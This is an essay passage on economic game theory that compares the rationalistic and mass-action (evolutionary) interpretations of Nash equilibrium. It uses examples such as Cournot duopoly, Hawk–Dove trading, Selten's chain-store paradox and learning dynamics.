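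In his 1998 essay, Weibull imagines an economist defending equilibrium in this way to a friend from outside the field. The economist adds that people must know the situation well and it must not change too quickly. The friend asks why economists don't prove the claim. Weibull considers evolutionary game theory an attempt to do so, but warns that the proof may fail because selection sometimes leads to behavior that is not an equilibrium.

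Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2006), in *Economic Darwinism*, found such a failure in markets where every firm competes with every other. In their model, the firms that earn least are sometimes replaced by newcomers with arbitrary strategies, and any firm may occasionally change strategy at random. To see the problem, suppose Cournot's two proprietors face a price of 1 minus total sales and their water costs nothing. In equilibrium, each sells 1/3 and earns about 0.111. If one raises sales to 1/2, the price falls to 1/6, and that proprietor earns about 0.083 while the other earns about 0.056. The first has lost money by leaving the equilibrium but now earns more than the second, so selection removes the second, who kept selling the equilibrium amount. The only equal sales at which neither can get ahead of the other by changing are 1/2 each, which makes the price zero.

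Equilibrium requires a firm to earn as much as it can, but survival depends on earning more than its rivals. These requirements can conflict when a firm can harm its rivals. They do not conflict in Nash's setting, because a worker who shirks takes nothing from the other workers, and because participants compare their own strategies rather than comparing themselves with their neighbors. The "as if" defense is therefore sound for the city of workers and firms, but much weaker for a market with two or three sellers, where economists most often apply Nash equilibrium.

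### Are the assumptions weaker?

The assumptions of the perfect-rationality account do not imply those of the mass-action account, so the mass-action assumptions are not logically weaker. The table compares Nash's premises with Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for two players.

| | Rationalistic account | Mass-action account |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's payoffs | Known | Not needed |
| The other side's expectations | Known exactly | Not needed |
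| People in each position | One is enough | A population, paired at random |
| Number of plays | One is enough | Many |
| Feedback | Not needed | Enough to learn what every strategy earns |
| Behavior over time | No condition | Stable frequencies |
| Choice | Best reply to beliefs | Only the strategies that earn most |

The mass-action account assumes less about people's reasoning than the perfect-rationality account does, but more about their circumstances. Each account depends mainly on one condition, which is stable frequencies for mass action and known conjectures for perfect rationality. Mailath's complaint about known conjectures applies almost as well to stable frequencies, because assuming that a population has stopped changing skips the hard part, which is explaining how it settled. But stable frequencies are easier to check, since an observer can compare the share of shirkers from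 one year to the next but can't inspect what two strangers know about each other's expectations.

The last row matters too, because players with bounded rationality do not all learn which action is best. Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, study large populations in which some people choose the best action and the rest do what most people do. In the example of 100 drivers and two roads, the equilibrium is 60 on the first road and 40 on the second. If fewer than half the drivers follow the crowd, the others adjust and the split doesn't change. If 70 follow the crowd, that split is impossible, since all 70 take the same road. If they are all on the first road, they take 24 minutes while the other 30 drivers take 21 on the second. If they are all on the second, they take 25 minutes while the others take 16. In both cases the 70 stay on the slower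 road because most drivers are on it. Bounded rationality supports equilibrium only if enough people respond to how well their choices turn out.

The mass-action account works best in cases like Mailath's example of a market, where traders meet at random and each deal is worth 4 in total. Two cautious traders split it equally. When a bold trader meets a cautious one, the bold trader gets 3 and the cautious one gets 1. Two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. The game has the same structure as Hawk–Dove, so learning leads the market to a point where half the traders are bold and both kinds average 1.5. The traders can reach this point without knowing what a stranger expects, which the rationalistic account requires them to know.

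Suppose that two governments in a crisis each choose whether to stand firm or back down. Their payoffs are the same as the traders', except that if both stand firm there is a war, worth −20 to each. These governments were not drawn at random from a population, and they will not play this game a hundred times. One could pool past crises, but the stakes were different in each, and a government that backed down never found out what would have happened if it had stood firm. The two governments could therefore hardly learn what share of governments stand firm.

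The rationalistic account can at least be applied to a single crisis, though it helps little with this one. The game has two equilibria in which one side stands firm and the other backs down, and a third in which each side thinks the other is about 4.5% likely to stand firm. The governments cannot determine by reasoning alone which equilibrium to play. They also probably don't know each other's payoffs, since each gains by seeming more willing to go to war than it is. In some games that nobody has played before, such as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, players can deduce what to do, so the rationalistic account applies without any appeal to experience.

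Mailath reports a remark by Andrew Postlewaite and Larry Samuelson that real life contains no one-shot games. People bring to a new situation the habits they formed in familiar ones. Learning can therefore help explain behavior in single events, but only loosely, because a habit of firmness that worked in trade talks may be disastrous in a crisis that can end in war.

### Equilibrium as advice

Some defenders of the rationalistic account would reply that a theory of rational choice tells people what they ought to do. Experiments on confused students cannot refute a theory of how perfect reasoners would play, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic do not show that arithmetic is wrong. Syll, in *Game Theory*, quotes a passage in which the game theorist is delighted to hear the theory's propositions called tautologies, "just like proper mathematical theorems". According to the Internet Encyclopedia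 of Philosophy, an equilibrium theory also has a practical advantage. It can remain true when everybody learns it, as Nash required of a rational prediction, whereas a theory that predicts a particular mistake can fail once people learn of the mistake and profit by doing something else.

Syll calls this way of theorizing "model Platonism". The charge is fair if the theorems are meant to predict how people will behave, as Nash's argument was, since he asked for a rational *prediction*. It has less force against theorems meant only as advice. In Nagel's guessing contest, "everyone should name 0" is good advice for the whole room, because if all the students follow it, none of them can gain by naming another number. Given to one student in private, it is bad advice, because the others will name higher numbers and 0 will lose. What a rational person should do depends on what other people are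 like, so the evidence about limited players bears on the theory of rational choice. Treating equilibrium as advice is safest where somebody advises all the players at once, as a traffic authority does, and Vyas and colleagues list this kind of prescription as one of the standard readings of equilibrium.

Another reply is that a theory should not require people to do what they cannot do ("ought implies can"), so a theory of good advice should include limited rationality. Ariel Rubinstein did this for repeated games by assuming that players care about the complexity of their strategies as well as their payoffs. This assumption leaves far fewer equilibria than the ordinary theory does.

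People who accept a proof may still decline to act on it. In Reinhard Selten's 1978 example, a chain store faces one possible competitor after another. Driving out a competitor costs the chain more than sharing the market. It will share with the last one, because there are no later competitors to deter. Knowing this, the last competitor will enter whatever happened before, so the chain has no reason to fight the second-to-last one either, and so on back to the first. Selten thought the argument valid but said that he would fight the early competitors anyway. He had met nobody who would do otherwise, and he noted that mathematically trained people saw the logic and still refused to take it as a guide. It seems likelier that the theory leaves out something these people know, such as the chance that a competitor who sees a fight will expect another, than that they are all irrational.

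### Dynamics in place of equilibrium

The opposite criticism is that the mass-action account doesn't go far enough. If people end up in equilibrium because they learn, then learning is the explanation, and equilibrium is just a name for one of the states where learning can stop. Learning also may not end in equilibrium. Wagner's *The Explanatory Relevance of Nash Equilibrium* shows that a family of imitative rules can miss the equilibrium even in games with two strategies and only one equilibrium, where one would expect it to be easiest to reach. Milionis and colleagues conclude from their theorem that equilibrium is "fundamentally incomplete" as a predictor of long-run behavior. They describe the belief that players will "eventually get there" as a common defense of Nash equilibrium that nobody has proved.

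The mathematics that Milionis and colleagues use suggests a replacement. A state is *chain recurrent* if play that starts there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Any process of the kind they study ends up among its chain recurrent states. But in the city of workers and firms, if people copy one another, the shares travel round closed loops that fill the whole range of possibilities, so every combination of shares is chain recurrent and the prediction excludes nothing. If people switch to best replies, only the equilibrium is chain recurrent. Economists therefore need to know which rule people follow to get a forecast from the dynamics, and in a real labor market they rarely know this.

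Equilibrium requires much less information, because it can be calculated from the payoffs alone. Any innovative rule that comes to rest must do so at an equilibrium. Mailath regards this as a real foundation but thinks the evolutionary models are too stylized to apply directly. He worries that the field will pile up small variations on its models, as the earlier search for a single "right" equilibrium did. He advises economists to keep using equilibrium and to be aware of what they assume when they do. Aumann had gone further in 1985, arguing that the concept's many useful applications, not any philosophical analysis of its definition, "lend it validity".

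Aumann's defense is reasonable in fields where equilibrium analysis has already worked. It does not help with a new game, where it is not yet known whether the analysis will work. The critics are right that someone then has to study how people adjust. But they have not shown that economists should stop calculating equilibria, which remain the natural first guess about where the adjustment will end.

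### One player or an average

The last objection is that the mass-action account answers a different question. Someone who asks what a particular worker will do learns that 20% of workers shirk. Weibull accepts this description, writing that the evolutionary approach studies how behaviors are distributed in a population, not what goes on in anyone's mind, and replaces choice with a process of selection. Mailath likewise says that these models do not represent individuals explicitly. On this reading, the eductive account is about individual reasoning and the evolutive account is about populations, so they are not rivals and it makes little sense to ask which is more credible.

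Nash would probably have agreed that the mass-action interpretation describes average behavior rather than individuals. He wrote of the "average member" of each population and concluded only that the average behavior forms an equilibrium. For many purposes, people need only the average. For example, a labor inspectorate deciding how many inspectors to hire needs to know the rate of shirking but does not need a theory of any one worker's behavior.

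A player can also use the average to predict what an individual will do, as long as the individual is anonymous. A firm that knows only that its worker was drawn at random from the city should put the probability that she shirks at 20%. This is the conjecture that Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires, and it comes from the same kind of record as their car salesman's. Weibull calls the two approaches complementary, and here they agree. They disagree again when the firm learns her name and finds that the last four inspectors caught her, because the city's 20% average, though still correct, is then the wrong probability for her.

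Nor does the rationalistic account say what any one worker will do, because its 20% is only the firm's belief about her.
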